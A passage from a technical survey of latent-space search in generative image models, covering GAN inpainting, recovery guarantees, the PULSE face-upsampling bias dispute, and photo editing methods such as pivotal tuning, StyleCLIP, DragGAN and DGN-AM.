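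It is harder to show that the latent search gives more realistic pictures. *Chest X-ray Inpainting with Deep Generative Models* (Sogancioglu, Belli and colleagues, 2018) describes three inpainting methods trained on 1.2 million patches from healthy chest X-rays. A medical researcher with more than 20 years' experience of reading such images then viewed pairs of X-rays, one of which had a filled-in square. Chance would give 50% in the last column.

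| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio on healthy patches (dB) | How often the expert picked the real X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Latent search (Yeh and colleagues) | 33.9 | 67% |
| Contextual attention, a two-stage network | 31.8 | 37% |
| Context Encoder | 26.3 | 59% |

This supports half of the reply, that the signal-to-noise ratio was a bad guide to what looked real. But here the latent search had the best ratio and its fills were the easiest to detect, the opposite of what Yeh and colleagues reported for photographs. With one observer and 160 pairs for all three methods, each percentage could easily be off by ten points.

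### What partial measurements can determine

Inpainting is one case of recovering an image from incomplete measurements. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, write the measurements as

$$y = A x^* + \eta,$$

where x\* is the true image with n pixel values, A is a matrix with fewer rows than columns, and η is noise. For inpainting, A picks out the surviving pixels. For enlarging a small picture, it averages blocks of pixels, and for a complete photograph it leaves the image unchanged. The search looks for the code whose image would have given the same measurements, by minimising ‖AG(z) − y‖².

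They proved that this works under certain conditions. The generator has a k-dimensional code and d layers with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. The entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the number of measurements m is at least a constant times kd log n. If the search finds a code ẑ whose measurement error ‖AG(ẑ) − y‖ is within ε of the lowest possible, then with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially as m grows,

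$$\|G(\hat z) - x^*\| \le 6 \min_{z} \|G(z) - x^*\| + 3\|\eta\| + 2\varepsilon.$$

The first term on the right is six times the distance from the true image to the closest one in the generator's range. The second comes from noise and the third from an imperfect search.

The proof rests on a condition that links images to measurements. Any two images x₁ and x₂ in the generator's range must satisfy

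$$\|A(x_1 - x_2)\| \ge \gamma \|x_1 - x_2\| - \delta$$

for some positive γ and a small δ. Two generated images that look clearly different then have clearly different measurements, so everything that fits the data lies close together. Random measurements mix all the pixels and satisfy this with high probability.

The recovery guarantee requires a constant γ > 0 such that the measurements of any two generated images differ by at least γ times as much as the images do. The visible pixels of a photograph with a hole usually don't meet this condition. If the generator can produce two faces that differ only inside the hole, their measurements are identical, so no γ works. The two-pixel generator G(z) = (z, 2z) meets the condition even when only the first pixel is visible, because changing z by 1 changes the measurement by 1 and the image by √5, which gives γ = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. If each pixel had its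 own code, the first pixel would no longer determine the second, and the guarantee would not apply. Bora and colleagues warn that their theorems may not cover enlarging a picture, although the method gave good results on that task.

The theorem assumes a good code but does not guarantee that gradient descent will find one. *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors* (2018) points out that problems of this type are NP-hard in general, so there may be no efficient algorithm that always reaches the lowest error. If the measurement error is small at the end of the search, ε must also be small, but if the measurement error is large, ε could be either small or large.

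*Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk* (Hand and Voroninski, 2017) proves a stronger result under stronger assumptions. If the generator has random weights and suitable layer sizes, then with high probability the loss has a downhill direction everywhere except near the correct code and near one other multiple of it. Trained generators do not have random weights, and *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) calls the assumptions behind such convergence proofs hard to verify in practice.

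In Bora and colleagues' experiments, the generator was a bigger obstacle than the optimiser. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, 25 random measurements gave the latent search as low an error as 400 gave Lasso, a standard method that assumes most pixels are blank. The search stopped improving after about 100 measurements, and Lasso overtook it beyond 500. The same happened with faces of 12,288 values, where Lasso was better beyond 5,000 measurements. When the target was itself a generated image, the search recovered it almost perfectly from very few measurements. For real faces, the error per pixel was 0.028 with 500 measurements and still 0.020 when the search used the complete image.

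Dhar, Grover and Ermon (2018), in *Modeling Sparse Deviations for Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, addressed this limit by letting the result differ from a generated image in a few places. The method can in principle recover any image, and it was more accurate than competing methods in their tests. The gains were largest when the generator was trained on a different kind of data from the images being recovered.

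### PULSE and the faces it chose

How much the generator decides became a public controversy in June 2020, over a method for enlarging tiny pictures of faces. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, start from a picture as small as 16 by 16 pixels and look for a StyleGAN face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that shrinks to it:

$$\| DS(G(z)) - I_{LR} \| \le \epsilon,$$

where I_LR is the small picture and DS is the shrinking operation. Each pixel of the input fixes little more than the average of 4,096 pixels in the output. The search takes 100 gradient steps from a random starting point, about five seconds on a graphics processor. Searching StyleGAN's original codes gave poor matches, so PULSE lets the 18 layers have different codes and penalises the angles between them.

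Menon and colleagues reject squared error as a goal because minimising it produces a blurred average of all the faces that fit. In a test with 40 raters and eightfold enlargement, PULSE's faces scored 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for real photographs and 2.92 for the best competing method. PULSE's signal-to-noise ratio was 22.0 dB, below the 23.4 dB of simple interpolation and the 25.9 dB of FSRNet, a network trained for this task. PULSE trails FSRNet by 3.9 dB, somewhat more than a free choice among valid faces would explain.

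The university's announcement, Duke Today's *Artificial intelligence makes blurry faces look more 60 times sharper* (2020), made clear that the faces are not those of real people. Then someone put a pixelated but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into an online tool based on PULSE, and it returned the face of a white man. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white.

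Researchers disagreed about the cause of the bias. PULSE's developers thought it probably came from StyleGAN's training photographs, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, also blamed biased data. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search. He got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN and the same picture by starting from different random codes. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, called it astounding that nobody had tested for the bias before release.

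Menon and colleagues added checks to the paper and found that neither a different sphere of codes nor more random starts made a difference, which contradicts Klingemann. PULSE found a matching face for 79% of pictures labelled Black, 83% of those labelled White and 87 to 90% of those in five other groups, so failed searches did not explain the pattern either. That left StyleGAN itself as the possible cause, and in an analysis they cite, 72.6% of its faces appeared to be white.

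A controlled experiment later showed that the search adds a bias of its own. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) trained a StyleGAN2 on pictures that were 20% cats and 80% dogs, then ran PULSE on 8-by-8-pixel pictures in the same proportions. PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs, but 10 of 500 dogs into cats. Cats made up 20% of the inputs but about 5% of the outputs. With a generator trained on 80% cats, the pattern reversed, and PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats.

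Their explanation is a short calculation with Bayes' rule. Suppose four in five animals are dogs, and a certain blurry picture is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability of a dog is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

A method that always gives the most probable answer returns a dog for this picture, even though it is rather cat-like. If no picture is more cat-like than this one, the method never returns a cat. Posterior sampling instead draws an answer at random according to its probability, so it would return a cat for this picture a third of the time. In the experiment, posterior sampling turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats, and about 18% of its outputs were cats.

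This still means that 56% of cats but only 12% of dogs came out as the wrong animal. Jalal and colleagues proved that if one group is a majority and the measurements can't always distinguish it from others, no method can both keep the groups' shares correct and get each group right equally often. They prefer correct shares, partly because posterior sampling achieves them however people are divided into groups, even if the groups aren't known in advance.

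Balanced training data reduce the problem but don't remove it, so LeCun and Klingemann were each partly right. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) trained PULSE's generator once on faces that were more than 80% white and once on a set balanced across seven racial categories. They then gave PULSE averaged faces of 4 by 4 pixels, which carry no usable information about race. With the unbalanced data, an automatic classifier labelled nearly all the outputs white. With the balanced data, it labelled none of them white and put almost all of them in the Southeast Asian and Latino categories. The classifier is only about 71% accurate on such photographs, but errors of that size can't produce such a lopsided result.

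### Finding several answers

If many images fit the data, a user may want to see more than one. PULSE can find others by starting again from another random point, but each one requires a full search, and two searches may produce nearly the same face. *Exploring the Solution Space of Linear Inverse Problems with GAN Latent Geometry* (Montanaro, Valsesia and Magli, 2022) proposes a faster method, e-GLASS, which searches once and then moves away from the first solution in directions that leave the measurements unchanged.

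At the first solution, e-GLASS calculates how strongly each direction in latent space changes the measurements and the picture, using LPIPS to measure the change in the picture. It picks a direction that changes the picture a lot and subtracts the parts that would alter the measurements. Suppose the latent code has two numbers, the picture changes most along (0.6, 0.8), and the measurements change only along (1, 0). Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8). Moving in that direction changes the picture while the measurements stay almost the same.

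In a test on enlarging pictures, the subtraction reduced the measurement error from 0.024–0.045 to 0.003–0.005. Montanaro and colleagues accept anything below 0.01. A dog's coat and ears still changed visibly. Finding ten solutions to the enlarging problem took about an hour, compared with almost ten hours for repeated PULSE searches. For a face with a hole around the mouth, the solutions differed in beard and lip thickness.

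The method finds other completions that the generator can produce near the first one. It doesn't indicate how probable each alternative is. Because it takes small steps from one starting point, it would probably not get from a dog to a cat, even if the cat were equally possible.

### Inpainting with diffusion models

By 2025 inpainting had also moved to diffusion models, and GAN search remained useful mainly as a baseline. Laszkiewicz and colleagues included PULSE as a baseline in their comparison, alongside encoders and two diffusion-type methods.

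The newer methods have kept the two parts of Yeh and colleagues' loss, agreement with the data and realism. For faces, Jalal and colleagues used a network that estimates how to change an image to make it more probable, the gradient of log p(x). They repeatedly update the image itself:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma_t \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) + \gamma_t \nabla \log p(x_t) + \sqrt{2\gamma_t}\,\xi_t.$$

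The first gradient improves the match with the measurements, and the second makes the image more realistic. The random noise ξ_t keeps the process from converging on a single best image, so with small enough steps it produces a random sample from all the images that fit.

These methods still depend on their training data. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested several of them by enlarging recognisable faces of 16 by 16 pixels. After training on the mostly white set, the diffusion method DDRM changed the apparent racial category of 68% of the faces, and PULSE did so for 65%. After training on the balanced set, the figures were 36% for DDRM and 59% for PULSE. For Jalal and colleagues' posterior sampling, they were 33% with the mostly white set and 31% with the balanced one, though its pictures were often blurry.

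## Reconstructing and editing photographs

Editing a photograph by latent-space search starts with GAN inversion, which finds a code z₀ whose image is close to the photograph. An edit then changes z₀ to z₁, and the generator produces the edited image G(z₁). When restoring a damaged picture, one can paste the surviving pixels over the result, but an edit may change any pixel, so errors in the reconstruction, such as the wrong nose shape or shirt pattern, usually remain after the edit. Researchers have dealt with this either by transferring only the change to the original photograph or by improving the reconstruction until it can replace the photograph.

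### Brush strokes as constraints

In 2016, Zhu and colleagues trained separate generators on shoes, handbags, shirts, churches and landscapes. The shoe generator's reconstruction error was almost three times as high for handbags as for shoes, so users needed a generator trained on the same kind of image they wanted to edit.

The user draws on the reconstruction with one of three brushes. The colouring brush sets the colour of the pixels it covers. The sketching brush sets the direction of edges in small patches, a description coarse enough to tolerate a badly drawn line. With the warping brush, the user drags a patch to a new place, and the system asks for the patch's colours and edges there. Each stroke g becomes a constraint: a property f_g of the image should take the value v_g. The search then minimises

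$$\sum_g \|f_g(G(z)) - v_g\|^2 + \lambda_s \|z - z_0\|^2 + \lambda_D \log(1 - D(G(z))).$$

The second term, with λ_s = 5, keeps the new code near the old one. The third, the discriminator term also used in inpainting, slightly improved the pictures, but Zhu and colleagues switched it off by default because it slowed the display.

After every change to the strokes, the search takes a few gradient steps of 50 to 100 milliseconds each, so the picture updates as the user draws. The search can also start from 64 slightly altered copies of z₀ and show the nine results with the lowest loss. A slider lets the user choose any point on the straight line from z₀ to z₁.

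The generated picture measures only 64 by 64 pixels and lacks the photograph's detail. Adding the difference G(z₁) − G(z₀) to the photograph produced artefacts, because the reconstruction and the photograph don't line up exactly. The system instead generates a sequence of eight images between z₀ and z₁. For each neighbouring pair, it estimates how far every pixel moved and how its colour changed:

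$$I(x, y, t) \approx A \cdot I(x + u,\, y + v,\, t + 1).$$

Here (u, v) is the displacement and A is a small matrix that rescales and shifts the three colour values. Both may vary across the image, but only smoothly. The system chains these small changes together, enlarges them to the photograph's resolution and applies them to the photograph, which takes five to ten seconds. The generator supplies only the movement and the change of colour, so the texture still comes from the photograph.

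Zhu and colleagues asked online workers whether 400 images looked realistic. The workers accepted 91.5% of real photographs and 14.3% of the generator's own images. They accepted 48.7% of photographs with a transferred change of shape, and 25.9% when the colour changed too. The transfer helped, but most edits still looked artificial. The transfer also can't supply anything the photograph doesn't show, such as the teeth behind closed lips.

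### Why a close match can be hard to edit

The reconstruction has to be much closer if the generated picture is to replace the photograph. Searching StyleGAN's W+ space can achieve this. Abdal and colleagues used this method to reproduce even cats, cars and paintings with a face generator. They also tested whether the resulting latent codes were useful for editing.

They tried three operations. The first blends two codes. The second keeps the first nine of a picture's 18 codes, which control its layout, and takes the last nine from another picture to transfer colours and textures. The third transfers an expression:

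$$w = w_1 + \lambda (w_3 - w_2),$$

where w₂ and w₃ are codes for one person with a neutral and, say, a smiling face, and w₁ is the code for someone else.

All three operations gave good results on faces. On other pictures, blending failed even between two images of the same category. Swapping the last nine codes transferred colours and textures but damaged the content, most of all in paintings. Abdal and colleagues concluded that any image can have a code in W+, but only the codes for faces are meaningful. Choosing a generator trained on the right subject did not solve the problem, because those trained on cats and cars gave poorer reconstructions than the face generator. The researchers attribute this to training photographs that were less uniform in quality and alignment. Shifting a portrait sideways by 140 pixels could also prevent the search from producing a valid face.

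Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, call this the distortion–editability trade-off. Distortion is the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction. Editability is how well changes to the code change the picture in meaningful, realistic ways. They demonstrated the trade-off by generating a car from an ordinary code in W, then searching the larger space for a second code that gave almost the same picture. The same edits looked good when applied to the first code but warped the car when applied to the second. Since the two starting pictures looked alike, the difference must come from where the codes lie.

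A code in W+ can depart from W in two ways: the layers' codes can differ from each other, and each can lie outside the distribution that training produced. Tov and colleagues designed an encoder, e4e, that limits both. It predicts a single code w and a set of offsets,

$$(w,\; w + \Delta_1,\; \ldots,\; w + \Delta_{N-1}),$$

for a generator with N layers that take a code. Training allows the offsets to grow only gradually. A discriminator that compares codes instead of images pushes each of the N codes towards the distribution of W.

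In *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) measured the trade-off on 1,000 celebrity portraits. They scored identity with a face-recognition network (higher is better) and applied the same change of pose to every code. The last row shows their own method.

| Method | Reconstruction error (LPIPS) | Identity after a single edit | Rotation from the same edit | Identity after turning the face 10° |
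|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in W | 0.40 | 0.82 | 15.0° | 0.75 |
| Search in W+ | 0.34 | 0.85 | 11.2° | 0.77 |
| e4e encoder | 0.40 | 0.79 | 14.6° | 0.72 |
| Pivotal tuning | 0.09 | 0.90 | 14.9° | 0.78 |

The code found in W+ matches the photograph more closely than the one found in W, but the same edit turns the face about a quarter less. A larger step can make up for this, and when every method turns the face by 10°, W+ still preserves identity slightly better than W, by 0.02. These measures would probably miss the kind of warping that Tov and colleagues saw in cars. The e4e encoder is no better than the search in W in any column, but it takes less than a second per photograph, while the search takes about a minute.

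### Adjusting the generator to one photograph

Pivotal tuning avoids the choice between W and W+ by changing the generator. Roich and colleagues compare it to throwing a dart and then moving the board to make up for a near miss. The method first searches W for 450 steps and finds a code w_p, the pivot, which is easy to edit but gives an inexact picture. It then fixes the pivot and trains the generator's weights θ for another 350 steps:

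$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \text{LPIPS}(x, G(w_p; \theta)) + L_2(x, G(w_p; \theta)),$$

where x is the photograph and L₂ is the squared pixel error.

The two-pixel generator G(z) = (z, 2z) shows why tuning the generator can leave the picture editable. The best code for the photograph (3, 5) was 2.6, which gave (2.6, 5.2). Tuning could change the generator to roughly (1.154z, 1.923z), which gives (3, 5) at the same code. Moving the code to 3.3 then produces about (3.81, 6.35), so the two pixels still brighten together, although their ratio has changed. Giving each pixel its own code would also have matched the photograph, but editing one pixel would then not have changed the other.

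Tuning changes what the generator produces from other codes as well. To limit this, Roich and colleagues draw a random code w_z during training and take a point 30 units from the pivot in its direction:

$$w_r = w_p + 30 \, \frac{w_z - w_p}{\|w_z - w_p\|}.$$

A penalty then keeps the tuned generator's image at w_r close to the original generator's. Without the penalty, tuning one generator to 12 people at once caused artefacts and shifts of identity in random faces, which hardly changed when the penalty was used. The whole procedure took less than three minutes for one photograph on a consumer graphics card.

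The choice of pivot is important. Tuning from the average code or a random one left substantially more distortion. A pivot from W+ weakened the edits, as expected from the trade-off.

Deep Generative Prior, a method that Pan, Zhan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Exploiting Deep Generative Prior for Versatile Image Restoration and Manipulation*, adjusts the code and the weights together:

$$\theta^*, z^* = \arg\min_{\theta, z} \; L\big(\hat{x},\, \phi(G(z; \theta))\big).$$

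The function φ represents what has happened to the picture x̂. It removes colour if x̂ is a grey photograph and does nothing if x̂ is intact. The method starts from the best of a few hundred random codes for BigGAN.

Adjusting a generator's weights to match one picture can make it lose its ability to produce realistic ones. To prevent this, the method's loss compares features from the GAN's own discriminator, which trained alongside the generator, instead of pixels or features from an unrelated classifier. The method also tunes the layers nearest the latent code first and adds later layers step by step, so that the layout settles before the details. When the researchers tuned all layers at once to colour a grey picture of apples, a newly formed apple did not take on the green of the existing one.

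Both safeguards helped in a test on 1,000 grey ImageNet photographs. A classifier recognised 49.1% of the pictures when they were coloured using a plain squared-error loss. Using discriminator features raised this to 56.8%, and tuning the layers in order raised it to 62.8%.

For intact ImageNet photographs, searching codes alone gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 16.0 decibels. Starting that search from an encoder's output gave 16.5. Deep Generative Prior gave 32.9, with an average squared error more than 20 times smaller than code search alone. In the examples shown, the reconstructed photographs could still be edited. Adding noise to the code changed a dog's pose and size, and changing BigGAN's class label turned the dog into another animal in the same position. Blending two photographs required interpolating between the generator's weights as well as the codes, because the weights had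 been adjusted separately for each photograph.

Roich and colleagues got poor reconstructions when they optimised StyleGAN's code and weights together from a random or average start. This may not contradict the BigGAN results, since Roich and colleagues apparently didn't use the discriminator loss or the layer-by-layer schedule.

### Directions from labels and principal components

Inversion provides a code but not an edit. The simplest edit adds a multiple of a fixed direction d:

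$$w' = w + \alpha d.$$

A positive α might add a smile, and a negative α might remove it. Two well-known methods for finding such directions are InterFaceGAN, which uses labels, and GANSpace, which uses principal components.

InterFaceGAN needs many codes w_i with labels y_i, for example +1 if the generated face is smiling and −1 if it is not. It looks for the flat boundary that best separates the two groups, by minimising

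$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(d \cdot w_i + b)\big)$$

over d and an offset b. The sum penalises codes on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets the weight of this penalty. The direction d is perpendicular to the boundary, so it is the shortest way across. Each new attribute requires new labels.

GANSpace samples codes without labels and finds the direction of length 1 along which they vary most:

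$$d_1 = \arg\max_{\|d\| = 1} \operatorname{Var}(d \cdot w).$$

Each later direction captures the most remaining variation at right angles to those before it. Someone then has to look at the pictures to find out what each direction does. The list may not include the attribute a user wants.

### Edits from a text prompt

A text prompt avoids both the labelling and the inspection. Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, combine StyleGAN with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector, and the vectors of an image and a fitting description point in similar directions. For a prompt t and a photograph with code w_s, the most direct of their three methods searches W+ for

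$$\arg\min_w \; D_{\text{CLIP}}(G(w), t) + \lambda_{L2} \|w - w_s\|_2 + \lambda_{ID} L_{ID}(w).$$

The first term is small when CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt are similar. The second keeps the latent code near its starting point, and the third rises when a face-recognition network detects a change in identity. A user who wants to turn a portrait into a particular celebrity has to lower λ_ID. The search takes 200 to 300 steps per photograph and is sensitive to the weights.

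The second method trains a separate network, called a mapper, for each prompt, using the same three kinds of loss. The mapper takes any photograph's code and predicts the step to add to it. It predicts steps in similar directions for different photographs. For eight prompts, the average cosine similarity between the steps for different faces ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles.

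One direction per prompt might therefore be enough, and the third method calculates it. It works in StyleGAN's style space, which consists of the individual channel settings that the layers derive from w. It first subtracts CLIP's vector for a neutral text, such as "a car", from its vector for the target, such as "a sports car". The difference, Δt, is the change that the edit should produce in CLIP's vector. For each channel c, it generates 100 pairs of images with that channel turned up and down and measures how far the change moves CLIP's image vector along Δt:

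$$R_c = \mathbb{E}[\Delta i_c \cdot \Delta t].$$

Here Δi_c is the difference between the image vectors of a pair. The final direction contains only the channels whose relevance R_c has an absolute value of at least the threshold β.

The mapper and the global direction suit different edits. Given the prompt "Trump", the global direction produced general features such as blonde hair, but only the mapper captured the man's identity. Given "without wrinkles", the global direction removed the wrinkles and left most of the face unchanged, while the mapper failed. Patashnik and colleagues attribute this failure to W+, where changing one attribute without changing others is harder.

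### Edits by dragging points

Text is a poor way to specify a position. A user can't easily ask for a nose to move 20 pixels to the left. DragGAN, which Pan, Tewari and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Drag Your GAN*, lets the user click on a handle point p_i in the picture and on a target t_i where it should go. The user can also draw a mask M around the part that may move. The search changes the code to minimise

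$$\sum_i \sum_{q \in \Omega(p_i)} \|F(q) - F(q + d_i)\|_1 + \lambda \|(F - F_0) \cdot (1 - M)\|_1.$$

F is a map of features from inside the generator, F₀ is the same map before the edit, and Ω(p_i) is a small disc around the handle. The vector d_i is one pixel long and points from the handle towards the target. The first term pushes the features now at q one pixel closer to the target. The second term keeps everything outside the mask unchanged.

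The search treats F(q) as a constant when it calculates the gradient. Suppose a row of feature values is 0, 5, 0, with the handle on the 5 and the target to the right. The loss compares the 5 with the 0 to its right. Because the 5 is fixed, the search can only reduce the loss by raising the right-hand value towards 5, which moves the feature to the right. If both values could change, the search could also reduce the loss by lowering the 5, which would erase the feature.

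Each step moves the object by an unknown amount, so DragGAN then has to find the handle again. It stores the handle's original features f_i and looks in a small square around the last position for the closest match in the new feature map F′:

$$p_i \leftarrow \arg\min_{q} \|F'(q) - f_i\|_1.$$

These two steps alternate, usually 30 to 200 times, until every handle is within a pixel or two of its target. Without tracking, the search soon started moving the background and could not detect when the handles had reached their targets. The search changes only the codes for the first six layers, which control shape and position, so colours and textures mostly stay the same.

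In 1,000 tests on pairs of generated faces, DragGAN moved facial landmarks in one face to their positions in the other. When it moved one landmark, the average distance from the target fell from 12.9 pixels to 2.4, and with 68 landmarks it fell from 16.0 to 4.7. An earlier method, UserControllableLT, reached only 11.6 and 10.2, though it took a fraction of a second. These faces came from the generator, so their exact latent codes were available. For photographs, the researchers first used pivotal tuning to invert the image, so the quality of the edit also depends on the inversion.

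Most of these methods either run a new search for each photograph or reuse a result calculated once. The times exclude inversion and come from different graphics cards.

| Source of the edit | Work done in advance | Work for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Brush strokes | None | Search, 50–100 milliseconds per step |
| Direction from labels | Labels and a boundary for each attribute | Add the direction |
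| Principal components | One calculation per generator, then inspection by a person | Add the direction |
| StyleCLIP, direct search | None | Search, 98 seconds |
| StyleCLIP, mapper | 10–12 hours of training per prompt | One pass, 75 milliseconds |
| StyleCLIP, global direction | 4 hours per generator | One pass, 72 milliseconds |
| DragGAN | None | Search, about 2 seconds |

### Attributes that change together

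An edit often changes more than the user asked for, because some attributes tend to occur together in the training photographs. Suppose a code has two numbers, one for grey hair and one for wrinkles. Most grey-haired people in the photographs are old, so their average code is (2, 1.5), while everyone else's is (0, 0). The difference between these averages is (2, 1.5), so moving a code in that direction adds wrinkles along with grey hair. Removing the wrinkle component leaves (2, 0), but someone has to notice the problem and find the wrinkle direction first.

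StyleCLIP shows the same effect on real faces with the prompt "grey hair". With a high threshold β, only the hair changed. As Patashnik and colleagues lowered β, the edit included more channels, and wrinkles and face shape changed too. A high threshold also weakens the visible effect. For an attribute such as age, which combines hair, skin and wrinkles, a low threshold may be better. The generator's training photographs may not be the only cause of these linked changes. CLIP's scores determine which channels the edit uses, and CLIP learned from captioned pictures in which grey hair and age also go together.

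The older directions have similar problems. Patashnik and colleagues compared several methods on gender, grey hair and lipstick, adjusting each edit until a classifier's score for the attribute had changed by the same amount. GANSpace's edits also altered skin colour and lighting, and InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit could change the person's identity. The comparison shows only example pictures, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. Abdal and colleagues' expression transfer avoids part of the problem by subtracting one code from another for the same person, so that age, hair and identity largely cancel out.

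When Pan and colleagues dragged a dog's head without a mask, the whole body moved. Many pictures can place the dragged point at its target, and the search tends to find the nearest one the generator learned to produce. A mask around the head kept the body almost still. Dependence on training data can also make an edit more convincing. Opening a lion's mouth produced teeth that the original picture did not show, and a horse's leg bent like a real one. But a human pose unlike those in the training data led to artefacts.

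### Faster encoders and the move to diffusion models

By 2025 encoders could match or beat pivotal tuning without a search for each photograph. In *MambaStyle*, Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder that predicts a W+ code and a feature map, which they add inside the generator to preserve details the code loses. They used StyleGAN to generate training pairs, with one image from a code w and another from w + d, where d is a known edit direction. They then trained the encoder to produce the second image from the first and d. When d is zero, it reconstructs its input. The method replaces the search for a code but still depends on edit directions that others have found.

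The table shows four of the 13 methods compared on celebrity portraits, including StyleFeatureEditor, an encoder from 2024. Lower values are better in every column. The last three columns give FID, a distance between two sets of images.

| Method | Seconds per image | LPIPS | Removing a smile | Adding glasses | Adding age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal tuning | 124 | 0.085 | 28.3 | 78.1 | 44.9 |
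| e4e | 0.034 | 0.199 | 51.2 | 119.4 | 68.5 |
| StyleFeatureEditor | 0.070 | 0.019 | 24.4 | 73.1 | 41.7 |
| MambaStyle | 0.023 | 0.025 | 27.1 | 72.5 | 42.8 |

MambaStyle is more than 5,000 times as fast as pivotal tuning and reconstructs the faces more closely. StyleFeatureEditor has a lower LPIPS error than MambaStyle and scores better on two of the three edits, but takes three times as long. LPIPS values are comparable only within one study. For example, e4e scored 0.40 in Roich and colleagues' test on portraits from the same collection.

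The editing scores are weaker evidence because, according to the paper, they compare the edited faces with the same faces before editing. On that definition, a method that changed nothing would get a perfect score, so a low score doesn't show that the glasses appeared.

All 13 methods use StyleGAN, so the comparison doesn't show how they would perform against the diffusion models that have largely replaced GANs. GANs remained faster, though some newer diffusion models that Chen and colleagues describe, such as diffusion transformers, need fewer steps per picture than earlier ones.

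Diffusion editors also have to balance accurate reconstruction against useful edits, and some of their solutions resemble the GAN methods. Null-text inversion reconstructs a photograph by optimising the vector for an empty prompt, which leaves the actual prompt free for editing. DreamBooth fine-tunes the model's weights on a few pictures of one subject and ties that subject to a rare word, much as pivotal tuning ties a person to a latent code.

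GAN inversion remained in use for more specialised tasks, such as showing a face from a new angle. *WarpGAN* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) inverts a portrait with a generator that models faces in three dimensions and uses the result to estimate how far each part of the face is from the camera. It then moves the photograph's own pixels to where they would appear from the new angle, and a separate inpainting network fills in the parts that were hidden. Like the method of Zhu and colleagues (2016), it keeps as much of the original photograph as it can and uses the generator mainly to work out how the photograph should change.

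## Synthesising images that activate a chosen unit

StyleCLIP and DragGAN search for an image that meets a user's request. The same kind of search produces an image that shows what a unit responds to if the objective is the unit's activation. Nobody knows in advance what the unit responds to, so the generator has to cover many subjects. One trained on portraits would return a portrait for every unit. In early 2016, most GANs produced small images of a single kind, such as faces or bedrooms. Nguyen and colleagues built their method, DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximisation), on a generator that two of them had trained on all of ImageNet.

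### A generator trained on a classifier's features

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained the DeePSim generator to rebuild photographs from the features that a classifier computes. The classifier was AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. DGN-AM uses the version of the generator for CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. The first fully connected layer, fc6, outputs 4,096 non-negative numbers for each photograph, and these are the generator's latent code. The classifier up to fc6 therefore acts as the encoder E, and the generator G learns to turn E(x) back into the photograph x.

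Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. For a photograph x and its reconstruction x̂ = G(E(x)), the sum is

$$L = \lambda_{img}\|\hat x - x\|^2 + \lambda_{feat}\|C(\hat x) - C(x)\|^2 - \lambda_{adv}\log D(\hat x).$$

The first term, the image loss, compares pixels. The second, the feature loss, compares the outputs of a fixed network C, here the classifier up to its last convolutional layer. The third is the adversarial loss from a discriminator D, which trains alongside the generator as in a GAN.

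Dosovitskiy and Brox removed losses to see what each contributes. With the image loss alone, the pictures are blurry averages. Adding the adversarial loss makes them sharp, but they no longer show the objects in the original, because any realistic picture that roughly matches the blurry one gives a low loss. Leaving out only the adversarial loss produces noisy pictures, since many unnatural images have the same features as a photograph. Without the image loss the method still works, but artefacts appear at the borders and training is less stable.

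Training with the complete loss reproduces features more accurately than training with the image loss alone, but pixels less accurately. On a scale where 100% is the average distance between two different test photographs, the image loss alone gave errors of 46% in pixels and 79% in fc6 features. With all three losses, the errors were 55% in pixels and 48% in features.

The generator produces exactly one image from each code. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that even if it also received random noise, nothing in the loss would make its reconstructions from the same code differ. The training data contain only one photograph for each code. Any variety in DGN-AM's images therefore has to come from searches that end at different codes.

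Nguyen and colleagues call the DeePSim generator close to a generative model, but not a true one. Unlike a GAN's generator, it was trained on codes that E computed from photographs rather than on randomly drawn codes. Its training imposed no distribution on these codes and added no noise to them, so there is no natural way to sample a new code, and the generator doesn't define a probability distribution over images, even implicitly.

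### The search in DGN-AM

For a unit h of the target network Φ, DGN-AM looks for the code

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \big(\Phi_h(G(z)) - \lambda \|z\|\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

It also clips each of the 4,096 numbers in the code to [0, 3σ], where σ is that number's standard deviation across the codes of ImageNet's validation photographs. Because each number is limited separately, the search can still combine values that never occur together in a photograph.

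Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of λ, step size and number of steps, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was, so choosing the settings with the highest activation would not have given clearer pictures.

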